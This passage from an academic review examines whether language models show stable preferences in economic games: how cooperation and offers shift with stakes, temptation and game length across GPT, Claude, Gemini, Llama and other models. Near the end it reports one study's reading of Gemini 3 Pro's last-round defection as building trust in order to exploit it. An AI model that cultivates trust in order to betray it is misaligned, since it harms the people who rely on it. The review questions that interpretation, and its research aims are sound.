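Under the logit rule, higher stakes move a stable player's cooperation rate for any one prompt away from 50 percent, and never across it. The published rates combine several prompts and all ten rounds, so they cannot be directly compared with this prediction. From the second round on, the prompt also contains the history of play, which may differ between low and high stakes.

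On the opening move, the model has seen only the instructions and the penalties, so earlier play cannot affect its choice. Han and colleagues report how far each model's opening cooperation rate, averaged over languages and personas, varies across the ten multipliers. A logit player's rate for a given prompt stays on one side of 50 percent, so it can change by at most 50 percentage points, and so can the average over any set of prompts. Grok's opening rate changes by 76.2 percentage points. Each rate rests on 400 opening moves, so sampling error is two or three percentage points and cannot account for the excess. A logit player who cares only about points, and whose expectations about the other player stay the same, could not have produced Grok's results.

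The opening ranges of the other four models are between 5.0 and 36.7 points, so this argument is inconclusive for them. Qwen3 still fits the logit rule badly. As stakes rise, its cooperation rate moves towards 50 percent under both personas, from 93 to 69 percent under the selfish one and from 3 to 13 percent under the other, whereas a logit player's rate would move away from 50 percent. Under the rule, a player who cooperates in 77 percent of decisions at ordinary stakes should also be within half a point of 50 percent at one hundredth of those stakes, because the difference in payoffs almost vanishes, but Qwen3 with the selfish persona cooperates in 93 percent of decisions at that level.

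Grok's curve also has two dips that a smooth response to stakes would not produce. Its cooperation rate is 81.5 percent at a multiplier of 0.25, 63.0 percent at 0.5 and 80.9 percent at 1. It falls again from 87.7 percent at 10 to 65.4 percent at 100, then recovers to 86.5 percent at 1,000. Both dips appear in all five languages, although the second is tiny in Chinese. At 0.5, the penalties are 0, 1, 3 and 5, the same four numbers as in the textbook payoff table. Grok may have reacted to the familiar numbers, but that would not explain the dip at 100, where the penalties are 0, 200, 600 and 1,000.

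After the opening move, players tended to repeat their previous move. In all five models, a player's own previous move predicted its next one better than the other player's previous move did. For Qwen3, cooperating in the last round raised the chance of cooperating again by about 75 percentage points, while the other player's cooperation lowered it by about 10. These estimates combine the personas, which probably exaggerates the effect of a player's own previous move. If one persona nearly always cooperates and the other nearly always defects, past moves will predict future ones even if neither persona responds to past moves. Still, about 60 percent of the ten-move sequences from Qwen3 and Grok consist entirely of cooperation or entirely of defection, compared with 9 percent of Claude's.

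### Small numbers, decimals and the story

The smallest payoffs are also written with decimals, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of small size from that of unusual notation. A model may split 0.06 into several tokens but treat 6 as one, and it has probably seen far fewer penalties of 0.06 than of 6 in its training text. However, decimals alone cannot explain the persona reversal, because Claude and Gemini have already reversed when the stakes are multiplied by 0.25, where the penalties are 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5.

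Han and colleagues ran a small check with Gemini. Writing the same penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed cooperation by about 1 point, while raising the multiplier from 0.1 to 1 in the three-decimal format changed it by 9.6 points. Extra zeros are therefore not the cause, at least in Gemini. The researchers did not test whether writing the amounts in words or scientific notation would change the model's behavior, but they suggest trying both. They also suggest removing the interrogation story or the persona, and describing the outcomes only by rank, without numbers.

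Unreadable replies, which counted as defections, probably don't explain the results. The researchers kept detailed records of them only for Gemini, which never needed a second attempt. For the other models, they checked that such defections were at most 2 percent of the decisions in a run. An error of that size could obscure a small effect like Claude's but could not produce one as large as Grok's.

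The results also look unlike the human evidence. In Han and colleagues' summary of that evidence, contributions to public goods change little when real stakes rise, and people who divide a sum give away a slightly smaller share. Responders in ultimatum games reject fewer low offers when the stakes are very high. Higher incentives make behaviour less variable more often than they shift its average. These effects are usually modest, tend to go in one direction within a game, and appear mainly when the sums are large relative to people's income. The models' behaviour changed most at or below the ordinary scale, where no person would see much at stake. The models were therefore probably not just imitating a human response to stakes, although they could have learned a distorted version of one.

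### What a constant share means

In dictator and ultimatum games, researchers raise the stakes by enlarging the sum and usually record the share the model gives away. Interpreting that share takes a different calculation from the one for the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a dictator has linear utility and each point she gives up becomes one point for the other player. She would keep everything if she valued the other player's points less than her own and give everything away if she valued them more. We can explain a division in between only if each additional point is worth less to her than the one before.

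Suppose a dictator divides a sum M, gives away g, and values a division at ln(M − g) + w ln(g), where w is the weight on the other player. Her utility is highest when the gain from giving a little more equals the cost:

w/g = 1/(M − g), so g = wM/(1 + w)

She gives away a share of w/(1 + w), whatever the size of the sum. With w = 0.25 she gives away 20 percent, which is 4 rupees out of 20 or 4,000 rupees out of 20,000. A model that had learned to answer "20 percent" would give the same amounts. Increasing the sum therefore cannot distinguish these preferences from a fixed percentage, which is the most natural form for a fixed answer to take.

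A changing share does not rule out stable preferences either. A dictator might want to give the recipient enough for a meal and keep the rest, so the share given falls as the sum grows. In the ultimatum game, the proposer also has to guess what the responder will accept. An annoyed responder might reject 2 rupees out of 20 but hesitate to reject 2,000 out of 20,000. A selfish proposer who expects this should offer a smaller share when the stakes are high, even if her preferences stay the same.

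A fixed answer can also look like sensitivity to stakes. A proposer who always offers the minimum of 1 rupee gives away 5 percent of 20 rupees, 0.5 percent of 200 and 0.05 percent of 2,000. The share offered falls even though the answer stays the same, so researchers should look at the amounts as well as the shares.

### Ultimatum offers from 20 to 200,000 rupees

Andersen and colleagues (2011) ran one of the best-known human experiments on stakes in villages in Northeast India, where a research budget goes much further than in a rich country. Their 916 participants played an ultimatum game over sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or about 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. The average offer fell from 24.2 percent of the smallest sum to 12.1 percent of the largest, although in rupees it rose from about 5 to about 2,400. The 12.1 percent average comes from only 24 proposers, and the drop from 14.4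 percent at 2,000 rupees could easily be due to chance.

These offers are lower than those in other experiments, where Araujo and Uhlig note that proposers give away slightly more than 40 percent on average. The instructions probably explain the difference. Andersen and colleagues wanted to see how responders would react to low offers, so they told proposers that a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount, and that the lowest possible offer would then earn the proposer the most.

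Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, gave ten language models nearly the same instructions and added a sum of 200,000 rupees. They also told each model that it already had either 0 or 493 rupees and should respond as if it were human. Their earlier paper, *Homo-silicus: not (yet) a good imitator of homo sapiens or homo economicus*, used models to replicate a prisoner's dilemma experiment by Yamagishi and colleagues.

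The new experiment used about 300 calls for each model, game and sum. The table gives the average ultimatum offer as a percentage of the sum.

| Proposer | 20 rupees | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Andersen and colleagues) | 24.2 | 17.4 | 14.4 | 12.1 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.5 | 38.9 | 38.7 | 28.1 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4 | 16.7 | 18.2 | 32.1 | 25.3 | 20.1 |
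| GPT-4o | 35.4 | 35.5 | 37.3 | 28.1 | 37.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 49.7 | 44.3 | 42.6 | 41.8 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.9 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.8 | 34.6 | 36.6 | 36.9 | 34.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 19.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.8 | 37.0 | 7.8 | 13.5 | 12.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 35.0 |

Two of the model names are uncertain because the paper's list of technical identifiers gives GPT-5 for the model labelled GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 for the one labelled Opus 4.1.

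Only Gemini 1.5 Pro's offers fall as a share of the total at every step, as the human offers do. Its average offer is about 1 rupee out of 20, 3 out of 200 and 6 out of 2,000. Polachek and colleagues suggest that the model takes the value of the stakes into account. A simpler explanation is that it offers close to the minimum whatever the sum, as the instructions recommend, so the share shrinks as the total grows. Kimi K1.5 offered exactly 1 rupee out of 20 in every call, and 1 rupee was also DeepSeek-R1's most common offer.

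Most of the other models' offers rise and fall with no obvious pattern. Claude Opus 4.1 offers 37 percent of 200 rupees, 8 percent of 2,000 and 13.5 percent of 20,000. It is hard to think of a ranking of outcomes, or a belief about responders, that would explain both the drop and the later rise.

Comparing offers in the ultimatum and dictator games provides another check. Polachek and colleagues expected a proposer who understands the threat of rejection to offer at least as much in the ultimatum game as in the dictator game. Anyone with stable preferences over the two players' earnings should do the same. Suppose a dictator most prefers an equal split. In the ultimatum game, a lower offer would lead to a division she likes less and would be no more likely to be accepted, so she has no reason to offer less than half.

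Only five of the ten models consistently offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game: GPT-3.5 Turbo (except at the largest sum), GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-4 gave away between 48 and 50 percent as dictator at every sum, but offered only 17 to 32 percent when the other player could refuse. These lower offers make it difficult to interpret its near-equal dictator splits as a preference for equality, although the ultimatum instructions contained a longer argument for low offers, which may have influenced the model.

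DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern. As dictator it gave away almost nothing at any sum, which is consistent with selfishness and also with following the advice in the instructions. Its ultimatum offers were slightly higher. The two examples of its written reasoning that Polachek and colleagues reprint both identify the ultimatum game, mention that people often reject offers below 20 percent, and settle on 5 rupees out of 20. This reasoning looks strategic, but it relies on remembered findings about the same game.

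In the most striking case of a constant share, Claude Sonnet 4.5 offered exactly 30 percent in all 1,500 calls, from 6 rupees out of 20 to 60,000 out of 200,000. It did so with a second version of the ultimatum prompt, which repeated the instruction "Respond as if you are human" near the end. Without the repeated sentence, its average offers ranged from 30 to 40 percent. A player with constant-share preferences would have no reason to change her offer because the prompt repeated an instruction from its first line.

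The repeated sentence had a larger effect on some of the other models. In the regressions, it raised Kimi K1.5's offers by 30 points, while multiplying the sum by 10,000 lowered them by only about 6. For Claude Opus 4.1, the figures were 21 and 9 points. Nine of the ten models also offered less when they already had 493 rupees, whereas prior wealth had no clear effect on people.

### Who is dividing the money, and with whom

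Araujo and Uhlig used much shorter prompts, which explained the rules of the ultimatum game in a few sentences and recommended no particular offer. Six models divided sums of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. Each model either played for itself or advised a person, and the responder was either a person or another AI. The table gives the average offer across these situations and the estimated change for each tenfold increase in the sum.

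| Model | Average offer (percent of the sum) | Change per tenfold increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1 | −5.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2 | +5.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | +0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9 | −13.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 | −9.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 | −5.5 |

Four of the six models offer a smaller share as the sum grows, as people did in India, while Gemma offers a larger one. GPT-5 mini's change is too small to distinguish from zero. Its constant low offer is consistent with both a selfish proposer who expects responders to accept almost anything and a model that has learned the textbook solution to the game.

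Araujo and Uhlig interpret the offers above half as a sign of altruism that may come from training models to be helpful. Some of these offers may instead be misunderstandings. The prompts use "distribute" for dividing the whole sum between the two players, but the required reply format uses it only for the other player's part. A small model such as Llama 3.2 3B could plausibly confuse the two meanings.

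The size of the sum explains little of the variation in most models' offers. For Llama 3.3 70B, it explains 5 percent, and adding the identities of the proposer and responder raises this to 68 percent. In the analysis that includes identities, the model offers about 92 percent of $10 to another AI when it plays for itself and about 20 percent when it advises a person. A tenfold increase in the sum lowers its offer by only 6 percentage points.

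## Do models defect more as the temptation grows?

Raising T alone, unlike changing the stakes, can give a player with stable preferences a reason to change her choice. If she puts some weight on the other player's points, she may cooperate when T is low but should stop once T is high enough. How high T must be depends on that weight, which nobody knows for a language model, so experiments with people are a useful comparison.

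### How people react to each payoff

Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, describe a payoff table with three indices:

TEMPT = (T − R)/T

RISK = (P − S)/P

EFF = (R − P)/R

TEMPT measures how much a player gains by defecting on a cooperator, RISK measures how much a player loses by cooperating with a defector, and EFF measures how much both players gain from mutual cooperation compared with mutual defection. Each index is a proportion, so multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change the indices.

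Changing a single payoff often changes two indices. For example, raising R lowers TEMPT and raises EFF, so if cooperation increases, an experimenter can't tell which change caused it. Gächter and colleagues therefore built eight payoff tables, one for each combination of low and high values of the indices. They kept R at 500, set T to 600 or 800 and P to 200 or 400, and chose S to give the intended RISK.

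Participants played for money and chose between options with the neutral labels A and B. In the first study, students and online workers each played all eight games and learned no results until the end. In the second, about 1,600 online workers played one game each. The table shows the percentage-point change in the average cooperation rate from the low to the high value of each index, calculated from the published rates for the eight games.

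| Change in the payoffs | Students, eight games each | Online workers, eight games each | Online workers, one game each |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEMPT from 0.17 to 0.38 | −9 | −11 | 0 |
| RISK from 0.55 to 0.90 | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| EFF from 0.20 to 0.60 | +10 | +5 | +8 |

Among people who played all eight games, temptation had the largest effect per unit. In the regressions, raising TEMPT by 0.1 lowered cooperation by 4 to 5 points, while the same increase in EFF raised it by about 1.5 to 2.5 points. But the effect of temptation disappeared when each person saw only one game. Gächter and colleagues suggest that the contrast between games draws attention to the temptation payoff. Only EFF had a clear effect in every group. RISK had no clear effect, although an earlier meta-analysis by Friederike Mengel had found it important. Mengel's result does not hold in the 36 games in her data that meet both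 usual conditions for a prisoner's dilemma.

The participants who played only one game each are the closer comparison for a language model that answers each payoff table in a separate call. If the model's cooperation rate didn't change with T alone, the model would be no less sensitive than these participants were. It would be more surprising if the rate didn't change with EFF either.

Individual people are not very consistent either. A third of the students gave the same answer in all eight games, with 25 percent always defecting and 8 percent always cooperating. About 31 percent reversed the expected pattern at least once, cooperating in a game with high TEMPT but defecting in the matching game with low TEMPT. One or two reversals in a model's answers are therefore weak evidence that it has no preferences.

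### The benchmark for a repeated game

These games were all one-shot, while most experiments on models repeat the game. Suppose that the game continues after each round with probability d, and that both players follow the *grim* strategy, which cooperates until somebody defects and then defects forever. Cooperating throughout is worth R in every round, or R/(1 − d) in total. Defecting now earns T once and P in every later round, or T + dP/(1 − d). Cooperation is at least as good when

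R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d), which means d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Pal and colleagues used the payoffs T = 10 + x, R = 10, P = x and S = 0, which give a threshold of x/10, matching the earlier limit of x = 10d. At x = 10 no continuation probability below 1 is high enough, because mutual defection pays exactly as much as mutual cooperation.

Raising x increases the temptation, but it also raises the loss from being exploited, P − S, from 0 to 10 points and lowers the gain from mutual cooperation, R − P, from 10 points to 0. In Gächter and colleagues' terms, TEMPT rises from 0 to 0.5 while EFF falls from 1 to 0. A model that defects more as x rises may be reacting to any of these changes, so the design can't isolate the effect of temptation. The human evidence favours the shrinking gain from cooperation as the explanation.

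### Five models from x = 0 to x = 10

Pal and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B. They asked each model for its move in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a previous round, 50 times per situation. The answers across the five situations describe a memory-one strategy, a rule that depends only on what both players did in the previous round. The actions were labelled L and R, the prompt did not name the game, and the models had to answer with a single letter.

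The table shows how many of the 50 answers were cooperative in the situations where behaviour changed most.

| Model and situation | x = 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, after mutual defection | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Gemini, first round | 50 | 46 | 47 | 37 | 31 | 24 | 5 | 14 |
| Gemini, after mutual defection | 50 | 36 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
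| GPT-4o, after mutual defection | 50 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5, first round | 50 | 50 | 49 | 50 | 50 | 49 | 48 | 8 |
| GPT-5, after exploiting the other | 50 | 32 | 30 | 19 | 16 | 13 | 11 | 1 |
| GPT-5, after mutual defection | 50 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 24 | 19 | 24 | 0 |
| Llama, after being exploited | 50 | 43 | 13 | 17 | 17 | 22 | 17 | 47 |
| Llama, after mutual defection | 50 | 48 | 50 | 36 | 28 | 28 | 19 | 13 |

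After a round of mutual cooperation, every model cooperated again in at least 49 of 50 answers at every x up to 9. All of them except Gemini also cooperated in the first round at least 48 times. Two copies of any of those four models would therefore cooperate in nearly every round from x = 0 to x = 9, and an experimenter who recorded only their cooperation rate would see no response to the payoffs. The models respond to the payoffs mostly after someone has defected.

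Claude Sonnet 4 follows the same strategy from x = 0 to x = 9. It cooperates unless it was exploited in the previous round, a rule that game theorists call Forgiver. An opponent who always defects against Forgiver earns 10 + x and x in alternate rounds, an average of 5 + x, while a cooperative opponent earns 10. Always defecting against Claude therefore earns more than cooperating once x is above 5. At x = 9, the defector averages 14 points a round and Claude averages 4.5.

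In all 50 answers at x = 10, Claude no longer returns to cooperation after mutual defection. Its strategy becomes tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. This switch happens exactly where restoring cooperation stops benefiting either player, which suggests that the payoffs affect Claude's choice, even though nine earlier increases in x had no visible effect. Claude still opens with cooperation at x = 10, though a selfish player would gain nothing from it.

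GPT-5 changes more gradually. As x rises, it cooperates less often after exploiting the other player and after mutual defection. Its opening move hardly changes until x = 10, where cooperation falls from 48 answers to 8. A patient selfish player would open the same way, since she can gain from repeated cooperation at x = 9 but not at x = 10. Of the five models, GPT-5 comes closest to constant defection at the top of the range.

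Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o both start with win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. As x increases, both move to grim, which in its memory-one form cooperates only after mutual cooperation. GPT-4o makes almost the whole change between x = 1 and x = 2 and barely changes over the next eight increases. Gemini changes over a wider range, and from x = 8 most of its answers also defect in the first round. It generally cooperates less often in the first round as x increases, as Pal and colleagues expected, though slightly more often at x = 10 than at x = 9.

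Llama 3.3's behavior is the hardest to explain. It always cooperates at x = 0, but after being exploited it cooperates 13 times at x = 2, 30 times at x = 3, 5 times at x = 5 and 47 times at x = 10. No fixed weight on the other player's points would make it more forgiving at x = 10, where forgiving gives up the most points. The sampling settings may exaggerate the swings. Pal and colleagues set Llama's temperature to 0, so when two answers are nearly tied, a tiny difference in their probabilities can turn 50 answers of one kind into 50 of the other. Near-ties might explain the reversals, but a player with a clear preference would not be close to a tie at both ends of the range.

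At x = 0, defecting earns a player nothing extra and leaves the other player 10 points worse off, so anyone who valued the other's points at all would always cooperate. After being exploited, Claude and GPT-4o never cooperated, Gemini cooperated 2 times out of 50, and GPT-5 cooperated 4 times out of 50. Simple altruism doesn't fit these answers. The models could be punishing the other player, discouraging further exploitation, or applying a learned rule of answering defection with defection.

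GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two models whose willingness to cooperate fell most steadily, are the two that reason internally before they answer. This fits the earlier finding that models follow payoffs more closely when they reason first, but with only five models from four companies, the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

### Changing how long the game lasts

Shortening the game has a similar effect to raising the temptation, because players then lose less by defecting now. Pal and colleagues tested this with the ordinary payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 by adding a sentence that gave the probability of the interaction ending after each round, set at 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5. The grim threshold for these payoffs is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At the highest stopping probability, the chance of another round is also 0.5, which is just enough for selfish players using grim to sustain cooperation. A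 model that cooperated in all four conditions was therefore not necessarily making a mistake.

Claude used Forgiver in all four. An opponent who always defects against it receives 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, which averages the same 3 points as cooperating. But the 5 comes first, so if there is any chance that the game will stop after each round, defecting is the better choice. With a stopping probability of 0.5, defecting earns about 7.3 points in total on average, and cooperating earns 6.

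Llama had a different problem, in that it apparently reacted to the presence of the added sentence regardless of the probability stated in it. Without the sentence, Llama cooperated in 49 of 50 answers after exploiting the other player and in 28 of 50 after mutual defection. With the sentence, it never cooperated after exploiting the other player and cooperated at most twice after mutual defection, whatever the probability. This happened even with a 1 percent chance of stopping, which hardly changes the incentives.

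GPT-5 and Gemini responded to the stopping probability. As it rose from 0.01 to 0.5, the number of answers in which GPT-5 cooperated after exploiting the other player fell from 43 to 9. Gemini's opening cooperation fell from 49 to 10 in the published counts, although the paper's separate table of estimated strategies implies 23 rather than 10. GPT-4o's cooperation after mutual defection rose and fell with no clear trend.

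In a known last round, defecting can't reduce a player's later payoffs. Pal and colleagues had each model play one ten-round game against every model, including itself. When the models were told the game would last at least ten rounds, they all cooperated throughout. When they were told it would last exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round of all its games, as a selfish player should, while the other four models still cooperated in every round.

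Claude and GPT-4o cooperated in the last of ten rounds, but never in 50 attempts at a one-shot version, which stated that there would be no further interaction. Gemini cooperated in 8 of its 50 one-shot attempts and Llama in all 50. The tenth round has the same payoffs as the one-shot game, and no round follows either. A selfish player would defect in both cases, and a sufficiently altruistic one would cooperate in both. Someone who rewards a partner for nine cooperative rounds could reasonably cooperate in the tenth and defect in the one-shot game. So could a model that recognises the one-shot game as the textbook case for defection and otherwise continues an established pattern.

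Affonso found that last-round cooperation varied more widely among newer models, which played ten-round games of known length against each other and against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. In the study's cooperation games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in nearly 100 percent of first rounds and 57 percent of last rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87 percent of first rounds, stayed above 54 percent through the ninth round, and fell to zero in the tenth. GPT-5 Nano stayed below 3 percent in every round. People typically cooperate in 10 to 20 percent of last rounds.

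Some of the fixed strategies always defect, so opponents' defections could explain a gradual decline in cooperation, but not Gemini 3 Pro's collapse in exactly the last round. That model clearly used the information about when the game would end. Affonso interprets this as building trust in order to exploit it. However, it is one of the best-known results about the repeated game that players should defect in the last round, so this behaviour could come from calculation or from memory.

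### When cooperation is already near 100 percent

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tested GPT-4o on three games that van Leeuwen and Alger had given to 112 people. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. In the trust game, the first player decides whether to invest, and the second decides whether to share the proceeds or keep them. In the ultimatum game, the first player chooses between an equal and an unequal offer. Each game had six payoff tables, and GPT-4o answered each table 50 times in separate calls, without written reasoning.

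GPT-4o cooperated far more than people did, and its answers changed much less with the payoffs. As first mover in the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated in 94 to 100 percent of answers, compared with 18 to 43 percent among people. Lu and colleagues suggest it may be applying a fixed rule of cooperating when possible.

The payoffs allow another explanation. Lu and colleagues fitted a utility function to the answers that includes a penalty β for each point by which a player ends up ahead of the other. Consider a second mover whose partner has just cooperated. Cooperating gives her R, while defecting gives her T but leaves her T − S ahead, for a utility of T − β(T − S). Leaving aside the smaller terms in the function, she should cooperate when

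β > (T − R)/(T − S)

The next table gives this threshold for each of the six games, with the percentage of second movers who answered cooperation with cooperation.

| T, R, P, S | Threshold for β | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 45, 15, 10 | 0.56 | 15 | 90 |
| 90, 55, 20, 10 | 0.44 | 20 | 100 |
| 90, 65, 25, 10 | 0.31 | 31 | 98 |
| 80, 65, 25, 20 | 0.25 | 29 | 100 |
| 90, 75, 30, 10 | 0.19 | 40 | 100 |
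| 80, 75, 30, 20 | 0.08 | 50 | 98 |

People cooperate more as the threshold falls, with one small exception. Their estimated β is 0.24, in the middle of the range of thresholds. GPT-4o's estimated β is 0.61, above all six thresholds, so a player with that preference should cooperate in every game. GPT-4o's near-constant answers are therefore consistent both with that preference and with cooperating regardless of the payoffs.

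GPT-4o's answers vary little, but the variation is also in the expected direction. The same threshold applies to the second player in the trust game, who can share for R each or keep T and leave the other player S. Across both games, GPT-4o cooperated 86 to 90 percent of the time in the three cases where the threshold was 0.5 or higher, and at least 98 percent of the time in the other nine. The difference is small, but hard to explain by a rule that doesn't depend on payoffs.

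The estimate of β comes from these same answers, so its agreement with them proves little. A better test would use a payoff table with a threshold above the estimated β of 0.61, such as T = 90, R = 35, P = 15 and S = 10, where the threshold is 0.69. A player with that β should defect there, while a player who always cooperates would still cooperate.

GPT-4o did react strongly to one payoff, the amount it was offered as responder in the ultimatum game. It accepted all unequal offers of 25 points or more and 96 percent of offers of 20. When the offer fell to 15, acceptance dropped to 54 percent, although rejecting it left both players with only 10. People's acceptance fell too, but only to 81 percent.

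Some of the gap between GPT-4o and the human subjects may also come from the experimental design. The human subjects worked through all the payoff tables, so they could notice what was changing, while GPT-4o saw one table per call. Gächter and colleagues found that the effect of temptation disappeared when people saw only one table.

Two small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated in any of these games, except by accepting offers in the ultimatum game. Lu and colleagues describe them as sensitive to incentives. A selfish player would also accept offers and otherwise defect, because even a poor offer is worth more than a rejection. In the prisoner's dilemma, though, their cooperation stayed near zero just as consistently as GPT-4o's stayed near 100%, and neither pattern shows much about how the models use the payoffs.

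### Agents trained to follow a utility function

Lu and colleagues also built agents with preferences they specified. For each agent, they wrote a utility function, calculated the best action under it in games with varied payoffs, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on a small set of these solutions with the reasoning behind them. One agent learned to maximise its own payoff. The other learned a preference economists call *homo moralis*, which gives weight κ to the payoff a player would get if the other player acted as she does, and weight 1 − κ to the payoff she actually expects.

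This preference makes a clear prediction in the one-shot version of Pal and colleagues' table. Cooperating costs the player x in expected points, whatever the other does. If both acted alike, cooperating would bring her 10 and defecting x. The advantage of cooperating is therefore

−(1 − κ)x + κ(10 − x) = 10κ − x

An agent with κ = 0.4 should switch at x = 4, and so should an altruist who values the other player's points at 0.4 of her own. Even a clean switch would therefore show only that the agent weighs the cost against something, not which of the two preferences it has.

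After training, the agents played the prisoner's dilemma, trust game and ultimatum game more in line with their assigned preferences than the original GPT-4o did. Those games are close to the training material, so Lu and colleagues also tested less familiar decisions, including one in which two firms repeatedly set prices. When the prompt emphasised competition, the selfish agent chose the price that standard theory predicts for competing firms, the moral agent charged much less, and the original model charged slightly more. When the prompt nudged them towards collusion, all three charged more than the competitive price, with the original model close to the monopoly price and the moral agent lowest.

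The original model's prices differed most between the two prompts, and the moral agent's differed least. Training on explicit preferences therefore seems to have made the agents less sensitive to wording, but wording still affected their prices.

In another test, the agents considered self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers if doing so saved more people. Both trained agents approved of such cars. The selfish agent became less willing to buy one when family members would be the passengers, while the moral agent's answers stayed the same. We would expect this difference if the agents were following different preferences.

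### Raising the return on a contribution

In a public goods game, players lose less by contributing when the number that multiplies the pot is larger. Huynh and colleagues varied this multiplier, r, in groups of three, setting it at 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9. In each of ten rounds, every player either contributed 10 points or kept them.

When a player contributes her 10 points, all three players, including her, receive 10r/3 points each. The next table shows the effect of one contribution.

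| Multiplier | Cost to the contributor | Gain to the other two together | Gain per point given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 6.3 | 7.3 | 1.2 |
| 2.0 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 4 |
| 2.9 | 0.3 | 19.3 | 58 |

A selfish player who expects no reward in later rounds for contributing should keep her points at all three multipliers. A player who values the others' points at 0.4 of her own should keep her points at 1.1 and contribute at 2.0 and 2.9. At 2.9, even a weight of 0.02 is enough to make contributing worthwhile. The three multipliers therefore cover nearly the whole range from strong altruism to almost none. They can't distinguish a player who always contributes from one who maximises the group's total, because both would contribute at all three. Separating those two would require a multiplier below 1, where contributing destroys points.

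Huynh and colleagues ran ten games for each combination of model, multiplier and language. They report that cooperation responded to incentives and moved towards defection near the end. This conclusion needs some caution because it covers both this experiment and their prisoner's dilemma with scaled payoffs. A change in the multiplier should affect any player who cares somewhat about the others, while a change in scale should not. Sensitivity to incentives is therefore evidence for preferences in this experiment but against them in the prisoner's dilemma. The prompts also included worked examples of the payoffs, which reduced the arithmetic the models had to do but may have drawn their attention to the numbers.

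### Levels and contrasts

How much a model contributes is a separate question from how much its contributions change with the payoffs. Suppose a model contributes 4 points when the multiplier is low and 6 when it is high. If a new wording raises these contributions to 5 and 7, the model contributes more in both cases, but the difference is still 2 points. If the wording instead raises both to 7, the difference disappears, along with the evidence it provided that the model uses the multiplier.

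*Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) shows that contributions can change even when the return on contributing stays the same. The researchers had agents play twenty rounds in groups of four, with a multiplier of 1.6 and 10 points per round. In some runs, they privately asked each agent after every round what the others typically contribute and what they ought to contribute, and included the answers in later prompts. This raised contributions by 0.6 points in GPT-4o mini, 1.0 in Llama 3.1 8B, 1.4 in Mistral 7B and 0.9 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

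The prompts also gave each agent a random cooperative tendency, so the absolute level partly reflects what the researchers assigned. The difference between conditions is easier to interpret because they drew the tendencies the same way with and without the extra questions. But a difference found in one model may not hold for another. When Muralidharan and colleagues added group discussion to the questions about expectations, Mistral's contributions fell by about 1 point, while the other three models showed no statistically clear change.

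Adding one sentence to the prompt can also change how often models cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. When Pal and colleagues added "Maximize your own number of points", Claude Sonnet 4 went from cooperating on the opening move in 50 answers to cooperating in none, although the prompt already described the reward as the total number of points. Raising x from 0 to 10 had never changed that opening move. GPT-4o and Gemini also stopped opening with cooperation, while GPT-5 and Llama always still did.

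Models also differ from one another mostly in their overall level of cooperation. Affonso reports cooperation rates from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, while people cooperate about 37 percent of the time in comparable one-shot experiments. Across generations, the rate fell from 50 percent in GPT-4o mini to 1.5 percent in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8 percent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 percent in Gemini 3 Flash. Neither change shows whether the newer models respond more or less to temptation.

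Cooperation rates close to 0 or 100 percent also make differences between conditions look smaller than they are. Under the logit rule, a change in payoffs that raises one player's cooperation from 50 to 73 percent would raise another's from 97 to only 99 percent. With 50 answers per condition, the second change would be almost impossible to detect. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing odds instead of percentages, but choosing payoffs at which the model gives mixed answers is more effective.

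## How can a series of splitting decisions be checked for consistency?

A player's response to a higher temptation can depend on what she expects the other player to do, but a dictator's choice doesn't. Economists can therefore test whether any stable ranking of outcomes fits a series of dictator choices without guessing the ranking first.

### Tokens with changing values

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, asked 176 students to divide tokens between themselves and another player. The tokens' value differed between the two players and changed from task to task. In one task, a student had 60 tokens, each worth 1 point if she kept it and 2 points to the recipient if she passed it on. Each point was worth ten cents, and the experimenters paid out one randomly selected task. Most students made eight decisions, and 34 made eleven.

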